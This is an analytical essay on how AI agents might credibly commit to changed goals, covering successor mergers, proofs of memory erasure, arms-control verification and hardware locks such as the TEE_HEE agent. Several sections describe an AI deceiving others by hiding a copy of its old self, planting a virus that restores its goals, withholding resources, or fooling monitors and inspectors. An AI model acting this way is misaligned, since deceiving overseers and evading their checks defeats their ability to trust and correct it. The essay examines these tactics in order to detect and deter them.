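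Court decisions can also change how hard it is to remove a delegate. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that President Donald Trump had not given Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the procedural protections the law required before he tried to fire her. The court left open whether he could eventually remove her, as ABC News reported in *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026). On the same day, it held that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Sherman (2026) in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*. Congress had protected both sets of officials by law, but only the Fed governors' protection survived, and the officials had no say in the outcome.

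Even so, delegation seems to work to some extent in practice. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms giving central banks more independence strengthened their credibility and monetary discipline. Countries that pass such reforms may already be more determined to control inflation, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the reforms caused. Rotondi cites Adam Posen's argument that independence also needs a group in society willing to defend it. For an AI, the equivalent would be people who notice when it tries to dismiss its delegate and can stop it.

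### Building a successor together

The central bank remains at risk because the government that created it still holds power. An AI could avoid this by handing over everything it controls and shutting down. The programmer Wei Dai proposed something like this in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The post begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids both but leaves the owners with managers who may not serve them well. Two AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals.

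In its developed form, the proposal has four steps:

1. The two AIs agree on a design for the successor.
2. They build it in a place that both can watch, and each checks the parts and the code as they go in.
3. Each AI transfers its money, machines and information to the successor.
4. Both of the original AIs shut down.

Dai thought that checking the successor during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. An existing AI could hand over fake code, and it controls the machine that would answer questions about that code. With a successor, the observers start from empty hardware and see everything that goes into it. They can also choose a design that is easy to inspect, whereas an existing AI's design may be tangled and unplanned.

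An observer who watches the construction can learn which program the successor runs, but not what that program will do. The observer also has to trust the parts from elsewhere, especially the chips. The proposal works best between parties of similar ability. Two AIs might catch each other planting a hidden flaw, but Alice could watch the whole construction and miss one.

Tim Freeman, another contributor to these discussions, described a version in which only one AI needs to change. To prove that it runs a certain program, the AI lets the other party watch the construction of a new machine running that program, then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. In Alice's case, the machine only has to hold her reward and release it if she plays Nice, so she may be able to check its program herself.

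Dai also considered self-modification, in which each AI in a group rewrites itself to pursue the same combined goal. He expected this to work as well as merging if somebody could verify and enforce the agreement, and he suggested a trusted third party. But he asked who would act as the third party if AIs kept combining until only two groups were left. Joint construction avoids this difficulty because each side watches the construction for itself.

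The transfer also provides the commitment that Tennenholtz's program games require, where each player has to stay with the program it has submitted. Suppose two players each submit a program to a trusted workshop, which builds a machine to run it, or a single machine if the programs are identical. The players then decide whether to hand their moves in the prisoner's dilemma over to the machine. If both submit a program that cooperates when both players have submitted it and handed over, and defects otherwise, neither gains by doing anything else. A player who hands over can't swap the program later, because that player no longer has a move.

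### What if one side holds something back?

Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and each can make 40 of its product alone. A successor with both AIs' resources could make 50 of each. The table shows how much of its own product one AI gets, first with a successor that always divides its output equally.

| What this AI does | The other AI transfers | The other AI holds back |
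|---|---|---|
| Equal division: transfer | 50 | 20 |
| Equal division: hold back | 60 | 40 |
| With a safety clause: transfer | 50 | 40 |
| With a safety clause: hold back | 40 | 40 |

With equal division, an AI that holds back while the other transfers makes 40 by itself and also receives half of the other's output, for a total of 60. Holding back is better whatever the other does, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hold back and the merger fails.

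Making the transfer in small instalments doesn't solve this by itself. Each unit of resources makes 1 thumbtack if the thumbtack AI keeps it, but only 0.625 if it goes to the successor, because the merger raises output by a quarter and half of the successor's output is paperclips. Whoever is due to make the last instalment would rather keep it. The other AI can predict this, so it has less reason to make the instalment before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment.

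The safety clause, raised in later discussion of Dai's idea, changes the successor's instructions so that it pursues the combined goal only if both AIs transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone. An AI that transfers first now risks nothing, because if the other never follows, it still gets the 40 it would have got without the merger. The other AI gets 50 by following and 40 by holding back, so it follows. The order and exact timing of the transfers no longer matter.

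However, the clause also has to detect partial transfers. Suppose the thumbtack AI hands over three quarters of its resources and hides the rest. The successor thinks both transfers are complete and makes 43.75 of each product. The thumbtack AI uses its hidden resources to make another 10 thumbtacks, for a total of 53.75 instead of 50. If the successor later finds the hidden resources, it could cut thumbtack production by 10 as a penalty. Hiding them is then worse on average if the chance of discovery is above 0.375. The AIs therefore need a good estimate of what each owned before the merger, and each has a reason to understate its own resources.

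The AIs also have to agree on the successor's goals before either hands over control, because successors they built separately could have incompatible demands. Dai showed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) that rational AIs would sometimes refuse a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. In his example, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, so they can't both succeed. A successor that values both outcomes equally will pursue whichever is more likely to work, however small the difference. The AI with the less likely goal foresees that it would get nothing and refuses to merge. It would agree to a successor that gave each goal an even chance, but an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer a coin toss to the better option. The AIs could get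 around this by having the successor toss a coin after the transfer and then pursue only the winner's goal.

Dai's other case involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and any other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, so both try. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a try, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs therefore prefer not to merge.

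The proof by Everitt and colleagues that agents preserve their goals covers only agents that maximise a utility function. If the parties will accept only a successor that decides in some other way, they need a separate argument that it won't rewrite itself.

### What can the old agent still do?

Suppose the paperclip AI kept a secret copy of itself, which wakes up after the merger. The copy still wants a universe of paperclips, but the factories and the money belong to the successor, so the copy would have to defeat or deceive the successor to get them. If the AI had rewritten itself instead, the copy could have taken over everything the AI owned just by being loaded. In Alice's game, loading the copy may cost only 1, but if taking the reward from the successor would cost another 20, the reversal cost is 21, well above the temptation of 4. Proving that no copy exists is therefore less urgent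 after a transfer than after a rewrite.

This argument holds only for things that the old agent gave up. An AI that hands over a factory no longer has it, but an AI that transfers its passwords still knows them, so the successor has to change every one. For the same reason, moving digital money to an account that only the successor can open is safer than giving the successor the key to the old account. The old agent also keeps its skills. If it can rent computers and earn money, it may eventually become a rival, and the successor would then have to rely on its head start for protection.

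Acting through another agent, the last of the four ways back, also remains possible. Before the merger, the AI could build a helper, give it a budget and send it away with orders to take Alice's reward once she has it. A search for copies of the old AI would not find the helper, because it contains none. The safety clause should treat the helper as a resource the AI held back and count it among the AI's assets, just as it would count a hidden factory.

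A helper that doesn't belong to the AI poses a harder problem. The old AI could promise an independent company a share of whatever the company recovers from Alice. The company would then pursue the plan for its own profit after the AI had shut down, even though the AI had transferred every asset it owned. An honest successor that knew about the arrangement could warn Alice or cancel the deal, so the old AI would also have to hide it from the successor. It could do this by deleting any records that mentioned the company before handing over the rest.

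## How could others know that no copy of the old agent remains?

The old AI could deceive Alice without its edited self lying to her. Before changing its goals, it could store a copy of itself, arrange for the copy to take over after she has played Nice, and erase its memory of having done so. The edited AI would then sincerely but wrongly tell Alice that nothing of the old agent is left.

### Why the old agent would leave something behind

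The old AI gains more from successfully pretending to change (worth 10 to it) than from really changing (worth 6). If Alice can read its utility function, simply pretending won't work, but the old AI might really change the function and leave something nearby that later changes it back. Miller and colleagues suggest a computer virus, hidden close to the AI's code, that restores the old function after some period. The edited AI doesn't want to revert, so the virus has to act against its will. Questioning or testing the AI won't expose the virus, because the AI behaves honestly until the virus runs.

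The edited AI wants to find the virus as much as Alice does. Miller and colleagues predict that AIs with many different goals will take precautions against their own earlier versions. The edited AI could search its storage, delete any program whose purpose it can't identify, or move to a machine that the old AI never controlled. But the old AI could have planned for this, because it decided what the edited AI would remember and how well it would search.

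Precautions also reduce what the old AI gains from the edit. If a search lowers the old AI's payoff by 1, the edit is worth 5 to it instead of 6. If Alice would only trust a search that lowers the payoff by more than 6, the AI does better not to edit itself.

Alice still plays Nice only if q, the chance that the AI will revert, is below 4/9. The threshold is this high because she loses only 5 if the AI betrays her. If she lost 50, q would have to be below about 0.07.

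An imperfect search can be enough to reassure Alice. Suppose she starts 60% sure that the AI planted something, and that a search finds half of all planted mechanisms. Out of 100 such AIs, 60 have planted something and the search exposes 30 of them. It finds nothing in the other 70, but 30 of those still hide a mechanism. A clean result therefore lowers q from 0.6 to 30/70, or about 0.43, which is just below 4/9.

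The AI will also consider the search when it decides whether to plant anything. If the search finds a planted mechanism with probability d, and Alice plays Mean when it finds one, planting is worth 10(1 - d) to the old AI, compared with 6 for an honest edit. The honest edit is better for the old AI if d is above 0.4. If someone can also fine the AI 30 when the search catches it, d only has to be above 0.1. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), a draft proposal for checking AI computing between rival states, relies on similar reasoning. A cheat who must stay hidden has to get past every layer of checks every time, so the checks can deter cheating even if each one is imperfect.

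### Does a little doubt destroy the commitment?

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight errors in how the other player sees the first move remove the advantage of moving first.

His argument carries over to Alice's game. Suppose the AI either edits itself or fakes an edit, and Alice receives a signal, "edited" or "faked", that is right 99 times in 100. If she is certain that the AI edits itself, she will attribute a "faked" signal to error and play Nice anyway. But then the AI can safely fake the edit and get 10, so she can't be certain that it edits itself. If she is certain that it fakes the edit, she ignores the signal and plays Mean. The only stable outcome in which both act predictably is the one they would reach if she received no signal.

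Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out outcomes in which players choose at random, with fixed probabilities. If these are allowed, the game Bagwell analysed always has another stable outcome, which is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In that outcome of Alice's game, Alice always plays Nice after an "edited" signal and sometimes does so after a "faked" one.

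| Chance that the signal is wrong | How often the AI really edits itself | How often Alice plays Nice after a "faked" signal | AI's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 59% | 5.98 |
| 10% | 92% | 52% | 5.71 |
| 30% | 74% | 23% | 4.62 |

Alice is this lenient after a bad signal because the AI is usually honest, so many bad signals are false alarms. She is just strict enough that the AI gains nothing on average by faking. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with more players. It found that in almost all such games, at least one outcome of the game without noise still holds approximately when there is a little noise.

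*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. A leader earned 4.80 marks by committing if the follower responded as hoped, 6.40 by only appearing to commit, and 3.20 if the follower saw that the leader hadn't committed. Twenty pairs played five rounds under each condition, with new opponents every round. When the follower's signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of leaders who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's result predicts that commitment disappears, so the experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. But the students knew the exact chance of error and leaders couldn't change it, whereas an AI that hides a copy can influence how likely Alice is to miss it.

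Inspections also cost money, which creates a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move costs even a little, the players get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. If Alice is certain that the AI is honest, she won't pay to inspect it, and an AI that expects no inspection will cheat. Commitment regains its value when the model allows players to make mistakes.

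In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue that such results depend on the follower being certain what the leader has done. In practice there is nearly always some doubt, so looking is worth something. In their example, a firm doesn't know whether its rival can see its production decision, but it still commits if the chance that the rival can see it is at least three quarters. In Alice's game, the AI edits itself if the chance that she has seen its code is at least 0.4. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

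Alice could deal with the burden of searching by inspecting at random. Suppose each search lowers her payoff by 0.1, finds 80% of planted viruses and never raises a false alarm. The game then has a stable outcome in which she searches half the time and the AI plants a virus one time in 40. Each search has a 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 chance of saving her 5, so its expected benefit is 0.1, which exactly offsets the loss from searching. Planting a virus gives the AI an expected payoff of 10 × 0.6 = 6, no more than honesty does.

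It also matters that the search gives no false alarms, because Bagwell's argument relies on Alice dismissing bad news as an error. She can do that with a doubtful test result, but not with a virus she has found. A search that misses many viruses but never flags an honest AI can therefore be better for her than a test that errs less often but in both directions.

### Reading another agent's code

If Alice were an AI herself, she might inspect the other AI much more thoroughly. She could attach equipment to its processor, copy its memory, work out which program is running, and try to prove that the program pays her. But the equipment might receive fake data, and the memory might change as soon as she reads it. The AI may also be spread over thousands of machines, so there would be no single machine for her to examine.

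Even a perfect reading would show her only that the promised program is running. To rule out another program running beside it, she has to know how much computing power the AI has. If its machines can do 100 units of work per second and the promised program needs 30, she could use up the other 70 by setting it puzzles that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. An AI that keeps up has no computing power left for a secret program, unless it has found a faster way to solve the puzzles or has machines she doesn't know about. The puzzles would also leave it no capacity to defend itself, so it might refuse.

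An AI may also be unwilling to show its code because the code contains valuable secrets. Miller and colleagues suggest that a group of AIs could submit their code to a shared program that reports only their utility functions. They also expect AIs to favour utility functions that others can easily verify.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that inspection would be so easy. Training produces systems that even their makers find hard to interpret, unlike the AIs with elegant designs and compact goals that early writers often imagined. She thinks capable AIs might later rebuild themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them enough to trade. Several AIs could also jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether their commitments were honest, but it would take a lot of resources to run and would probably have to rely partly on each AI's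 history and behaviour.

She objects that transparency comes too late. Even if Alice could read every line of the rebuilt AI, it would take a lot of work to make sure the AI hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings first. It might have left a copy with a storage company, paid someone to reinstall it, or weakened a security system it planned to break into later. None of these would appear in its code. Leskelä adds that an agent could describe itself accurately and still leave out processes it had set in motion earlier. But she thinks a rule against hiding any relevant fact would be impossibly strict, since tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

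An experiment on monitoring computer chips illustrates the danger. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, during permitted work. He trained a monitor on these recordings to raise an alarm when the current looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he hid prohibited training among permitted tasks, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the chip's operator secretly runs training while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss later training. Alice would have a similar problem if she started watching the AI after it had prepared for her.

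### Why no message can prove deletion

Suppose the AI deletes its old self and sends Alice evidence, such as a log, a signed statement or the answer to any question she asks. Another AI could store a copy elsewhere first, then do exactly the same things and send the same evidence, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The evidence therefore gives Alice no reason to lower q.

A cryptographic proof can show that the sender has certain data or has done a certain calculation, but no such proof can show that the sender has kept no other copy of ordinary digital data. Alice therefore needs some physical limit on the AI in addition to its messages. For example, its memory might be too small to hold both her data and the old agent, it might be unable to reach any other machine, or the data might be in a form that nobody can copy. Each method below depends on such a limit.

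### Filling a known memory

If Alice knows how much memory a device has, she can fill all of it. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed a method for small devices such as wireless sensors:

1. The verifier generates random data as large as the device's writable memory and sends it.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting everything that was there.
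3. The device sends the data back, and the verifier checks it.
4. The verifier sends the new program.

The test device had 644 kilobytes of memory. If a 44-kilobyte old agent stayed in that memory, only 600 kilobytes would be left for the random data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device would lose at least 44 kilobytes of it and would have to guess more than 350,000 random bits correctly to pass the check.

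Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and sending it all back would take about as long. A short fingerprint would be quicker, but the device could compute an ordinary one as the data arrived, without storing anything. Perito and Tsudik therefore used a fingerprint that requires a key, and made the key the last part of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until everything has arrived, so it has to store the data. Their fastest version took 28 seconds to compute the fingerprint.

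They also suggested checking only a sample of the memory. If 640 kilobytes are divided into 5,120 blocks and the old agent occupies 51, a random check of 512 blocks will catch it more than 99% of the time. If it occupies only one block, the check will catch it 10% of the time. A 128-byte block is far too small for an AI, but it could hold the address of a copy on another machine and the password needed to retrieve it.

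The method assumes that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the procedure runs on a small part of the device that software can't change. The device must also have no outside help. If it can send the random data to another computer and fetch the answers, it can pass the check without erasing anything.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced the ban on outside help with a time limit. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an answer that arrives within a microsecond can't have come from a helper more than 150 metres away. If the device has kept a tenth of its memory for something else, it has a 90% chance of being able to answer each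 question, but only about a 0.0006 chance of being able to answer all 71. A device that has kept only a hundredth would pass all 71 questions about half the time.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven such methods on three small devices. All were feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. One method guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. According to the paper, these methods aim to remove hostile software from a device, not to destroy data permanently, so someone with physical access and forensic tools might still recover traces of what was there.

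These devices hold far less than the machines that run large AI systems, but size alone doesn't rule the method out, since sending a terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. Alice's greater difficulty is that she needs a complete list of the AI's storage, because the proof covers only the devices she has filled. The new agent can't be on those devices during the erasure, so someone has to hold its code elsewhere, load it afterwards, and make sure the old agent hasn't hidden anything in it.

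### Programs that run once and data that nobody can copy

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that a software agent could keep hidden copies of whatever it claims to have forgotten. It discusses one-time programs, which can run only once and destroy their secrets afterwards, as a way for an agent to forget something credibly. Practical versions run on chips with a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read.

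An AI could use a one-time program to give up its old self. It would encrypt its old weights, put the only key inside the program, and have the program do a final task, after which the key would no longer exist. Alice would have to trust the chip to destroy the key and know that nobody had copied the key or the unencrypted weights beforehand. Schlegel and Sun warn that attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by studying their timing and memory access patterns.

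An AI that wants to protect its secrets might also be more willing to be inspected by a program that forgets. The program would read all the AI's code, report to Alice whether the AI will pay her, and delete everything else it had learned.

Quantum certified deletion, which Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam introduced in 2020, uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The sender encrypts a message and stores it in quantum particles, mixed with others that serve as checks. The recipient doesn't know which particles are which and can measure each one in two ways. The first reads the message but gives random results on the checks, while the second gives the right results on the checks but destroys the message. To prove deletion, the recipient measures every particle the second way and returns the results. A recipient who has read the message instead has to guess the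 checks, and the chance of guessing 20 correctly is about one in a million. Once the results pass, the recipient can't recover the message even with the encryption key.

The method could show that someone destroyed a backup that they had received in this form and never decrypted. It can't show that the AI's old code is gone, because the AI has been running that code as ordinary data. Whoever encrypted the backup may also still have the original. Quantum particles are also hard to store for long periods.

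### What arms inspectors can and can't show

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar question, since a state that gives up its weapons could keep some hidden. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and revealed the programme in 1993. To judge whether its declaration was complete, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared the uranium it declared with the operating records of the plant that had enriched it. They found no sign that anything was missing. South Africa had also destroyed many of its design documents, which made the weapons harder to rebuild but left the inspectors with less evidence.

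Uranium is easier to account for than software. A weapon needs many kilograms of it, and material diverted to a hidden bomb is missing from the declared stock, whereas copying an AI removes nothing. Inspectors can instead count the chips and storage that a copy would need, but a copy that isn't running needs only some disk space.

Inspectors could also watch for copies leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a tap on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of the data passing through, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The design also tries to block hidden signals, such as messages coded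 in the timing of data. But the taps would have no record of a copy that left before they were installed.

They would also give inspectors no information about a data centre that the owner never declared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves hidden data centres outside its scope, though it calls them a very important problem. The paper also reports that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic instruments that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Attackers can sabotage a chip in ways almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

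Whistleblowers may expose a site that instruments miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom could report an undeclared data centre or a false declaration. But an AI may need no accomplices to hide a copy of itself, so there may be no insider to report it.

Arms control has gone ahead without certainty that every violation would be detected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) quotes US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He still supported the treaty on intermediate-range missiles because he judged its layers of checks to be effective.

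Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible. A state can't unlearn how to make a bomb, so specialists usually treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the time and cost of rebuilding. A state that has dismantled its warheads but kept its enrichment plants could rearm much sooner than one that has also closed the plants and lost its trained staff.

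Alice can measure an AI's rewrite in the same way, by asking how soon the old agent could return. If her reward is due in a week and rebuilding the old agent without a copy would take three months of training, she can ignore the risk of rebuilding for this promise. But if a copy exists, the AI could load it in minutes, so the training time and the cost of the chips would not protect her.

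## What hardware could stop an AI from being changed back?

A software rule against changing an AI back fails if the AI can rewrite the layer beneath it, so a lasting lock has to start in hardware that no program can alter. Chip makers already build such hardware, mainly to keep attackers from loading their own code onto phones and servers. An AI could use it to stop its operator (the person or company that runs its machine) from restoring its old decision procedure, and to stop itself from doing so later.

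### What each part prevents

Read-only memory holds data that the factory fixes when it makes the chip, and no program can change it afterwards. One-time fuses let the chip's owner permanently store data later. Each fuse is a tiny link that the chip can burn through but can't repair, so a stored 0 can become a 1 but never go back. Both have far too little room for a modern AI, but they can hold a hash of it, which in one common form takes up 384 bits however large the AI is.

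A stored hash has no effect until the machine checks something against it. In a verified start-up, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It computes the hash of the next program and runs that program only if the result matches the hash stored in the fuses. The second program checks a third in the same way, and so on up to the AI's weights. If an operator swaps in the old weights, the machine won't start them.

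*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a looser check, Secure Boot, under which a device runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Unlike a machine that stores a hash and can run only one program, a machine that stores a public key can run any program that the holder of the secret key approves. That person can therefore repair the AI, but can also release it from its commitment.

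The old agent may also have a valid signature, because it was once the approved version. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with rollback protection runs only firmware whose version number is higher than a counter in secure memory. If the old agent is version 6 and the edited one is version 7, setting the counter to 6 blocks the old agent, and nobody can lower a counter made of fuses. But whoever holds the signing key can re-sign the old agent as version 8, so the counter only stops people who have an old copy but not the key.

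After the start-up checks, the operator could still read the running AI's passwords from memory or alter its code there. A protected chip area, or trusted execution environment, prevents this by isolating a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which AI work on Nvidia's Hopper chips ran at most 7% slower under such protection.

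The protected area can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which program it is running. Alice can detect a change by asking for a new report, but attestation doesn't prevent the change. The chip signs these reports with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports.

The lock therefore needs a way to destroy that key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in an enclosure that detects tampering and wipes the chip's secrets, including its signing key. The enclosure could also make the chip useless by burning many microscopic fuses. The enclosure's detection system would be separate from the other electronics so that nobody could set it off remotely.

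A cheaper enclosure would only show that someone had opened it. Petrie and Aarne think that is enough if Alice wants to know what the AI has done. If she is relying on what it will do next, the chip has to disable itself before an attacker can get around its rules. Otherwise, an operator who doesn't mind being caught could get around them openly.

### A lock for one year

Suppose the AI in Alice's game wants to fix its decision procedure for a year. The reward is money, due within the year, and the AI has published its edited program. The lock could work like this:

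1. The operator buys a sealed machine with new chips. Each chip has its own secret key, and the maker has certified the matching public key.
2. The operator burns the hash of the edited program into the fuses. For a year, the machine will start nothing else.
3. The edited program starts in the protected area and opens an account with a password that it creates there. The operator pays the reward and a deposit into the account.
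4. Alice sends the machine a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains the program's hash, the account's address and her number, which shows that the report is new. She compares the hash with that of the published program and checks the balance.
5. She plays Nice. The program pays her the reward and then returns the deposit to the operator.
6. If anyone opens the enclosure before then, the chip erases its keys and nobody can move the money.

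The machine needs a way to detect when the year is over, and Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for guarantees of this kind. The operator controls which messages reach the machine, and Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can therefore block any signal telling the chip to stop. The lock avoids this problem if it opens only when it receives a signed message from a time service confirming that the year has passed, because blocking that message only keeps the lock shut for longer.

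The operator might instead switch the machine off on the first day, wait out the year, start the old agent and take the money. To prevent this, the chip can derive the account's key from the hash of the program that is running. The old agent has a different hash, so it gets a different key and can't open the account.

The table assumes that the operator has the same payoffs as the AI and that the deposit is worth 1. The reward is worth 4, because keeping it yields 10 and paying it yields 6.

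| What the operator does after Alice plays Nice | What happens | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the machine running | Alice gets the reward and the operator gets the deposit back | 6 |
| Runs the old agent on another machine | The locked machine pays Alice anyway | 6 |
| Replaces the edited program with the old agent | The machine doesn't start, and the money stays in the account | 5 |
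| Switches the machine off for good | The money stays in the account | 5 |
| Opens the enclosure | The chip erases its keys, and the machine is ruined | Below 5 |

The operator can't get 10 in any of these ways. Without the deposit, switching the machine off would also be worth 6 to the operator. The operator could then threaten to do so unless Alice agreed to hand back half the reward, and would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Fire, bankruptcy or spite could still leave the reward stuck in the account, but Alice can accept a total risk of up to 4/9.

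The lock is much weaker when the AI promises something outside the machine. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if a commitment depends on changing an agent's weights so that it takes some action, "the user could simply shut the agent down". In the design above, the operator doesn't profit from shutting the machine down because the money is inside it. If the AI had promised Alice a year of legal advice, the operator could switch it off, and the machine could not provide the advice.

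Running a different program elsewhere would be another way around the lock. If the AI promised not to compete with Alice's business, the locked copy would keep the promise while the old version competed with her from a rented server. The operator could also ignore the locked AI's output. If the AI ordered a warehouse to send Alice her goods, the staff could leave them on the shelf. Contracts that run on a blockchain have a similar weakness, as Chan and colleagues observe, because they need a reliable digital source for facts about the physical world.

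### An AI with its own passwords

In 2024, members of the AI developer Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots built a small lock of this type. Their agent, TEE_HEE, had sole control of an account on the social network X. Phala, whose software the agent ran on, dates the agent's launch to 29 October. The builders wanted to prove that no person was writing the agent's posts, and Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains their method.

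A program in a protected area of an Intel chip received the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated. It logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the account to the new email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that a person could use to get back in. The agent then posted on X every 30 minutes. It also held the key to a digital wallet, which the program had created inside the protected area.

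The chip produced its attestation just after the password change. The builders describe four main fields:

- a hash of the whole software image and its start-up settings
- data chosen by the program, in this case the name of the X account
- the hardware configuration, including whether the start-up software was a version known to be secure
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel

Anyone could build the published code, compute its hash and compare it with the first field. The program added the account's name only after taking over the account, so a report containing that name showed that the builders no longer had the password.

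After seven days, the program printed the passwords to a log so that the builders could recover the account. If the agent had promised Alice on the first day to post something on the fifth, the builders couldn't have logged in and deleted the post. A promise to post on the eighth day would have been no more credible than the builders' word. For a lock with an end date to protect Alice, her reward has to arrive before the lock opens.

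The builders acknowledged two gaps. They could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran the agent, and the language model that wrote the posts ran outside the protected area. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, an outside service, which the builders trusted to run the model faithfully. The attestation therefore covered the program that held the passwords but not the model that decided what to say. The second gap would be the serious one for Alice, because an AI that wants to prove it has a new decision procedure has to put the whole procedure inside the protected area.

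### Forgetting as a commitment

The builders had to make sure they never saw the new passwords, because people can't forget on purpose. A program in a protected area can delete information it has received, and Schlegel and Sun show that this ability can take the place of a promise.

The clearest example, credited to Wei Dai, is a pharmacist who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the medicine at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A pharmacist with a normal memory charges 0.3 on the first day. Buying then shows that a customer values the medicine highly, so on the second day the pharmacist charges those buyers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. Customers foresee this, so only those who value the medicine at 0.6 or more buy on the first day. These 40% of customers pay 0.9 over the two days. Another 30% wait and pay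 0.3 on the second day, and the rest never buy. The pharmacist earns an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 per customer.

A pharmacist who forgets each customer overnight learns nothing from the first sale and charges 0.5 on both days. Half the customers buy on both days, so the pharmacist earns an average of 0.5 per customer over the two days. The pharmacist could earn the same by promising not to use what the first sale reveals, but would be tempted to break the promise on the second day. Forgetting removes the information that creates this temptation.

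Forgetting can also make a bargainer harder to wear down. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet and the seller asks $10,000. Each suspects the other may be too stubborn ever to give way, and both waste time holding out to encourage that suspicion. Schlegel and Sun then let the buyer keep forgetting how long the haggling has gone on. They construct an equilibrium in which the buyer always offers $4,000 and the seller, seeing that the buyer has chosen to forget, accepts.

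In both examples the other party knows the forgetting is real. An AI could use the same method to make its old self harder to rebuild. If the records of its past behaviour had only ever existed inside protected areas, the program there could delete them and the chip could attest that this program had run. This would help little if the AI has run on ordinary machines, as most have.

### Chips that enforce agreements

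Petrie and colleagues propose building such protection into AI chips from the start, by placing a second, open-source processor in the sealed enclosure, between the AI chip and the rest of the world. All data going in and out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt a model so that only certain other chips could read it. It could also log every chip that had received the model. If an AI had run on these chips since its training, the logs could show that its weights had never left a known group of machines. People could then search for hidden copies by checking the logs.

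The chips could also enforce what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. A user could tie their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, without being able to withdraw, and could prove to others that the rules were in force. For example, two rival AI companies might each agree not to train a model above a certain size if the other does the same.

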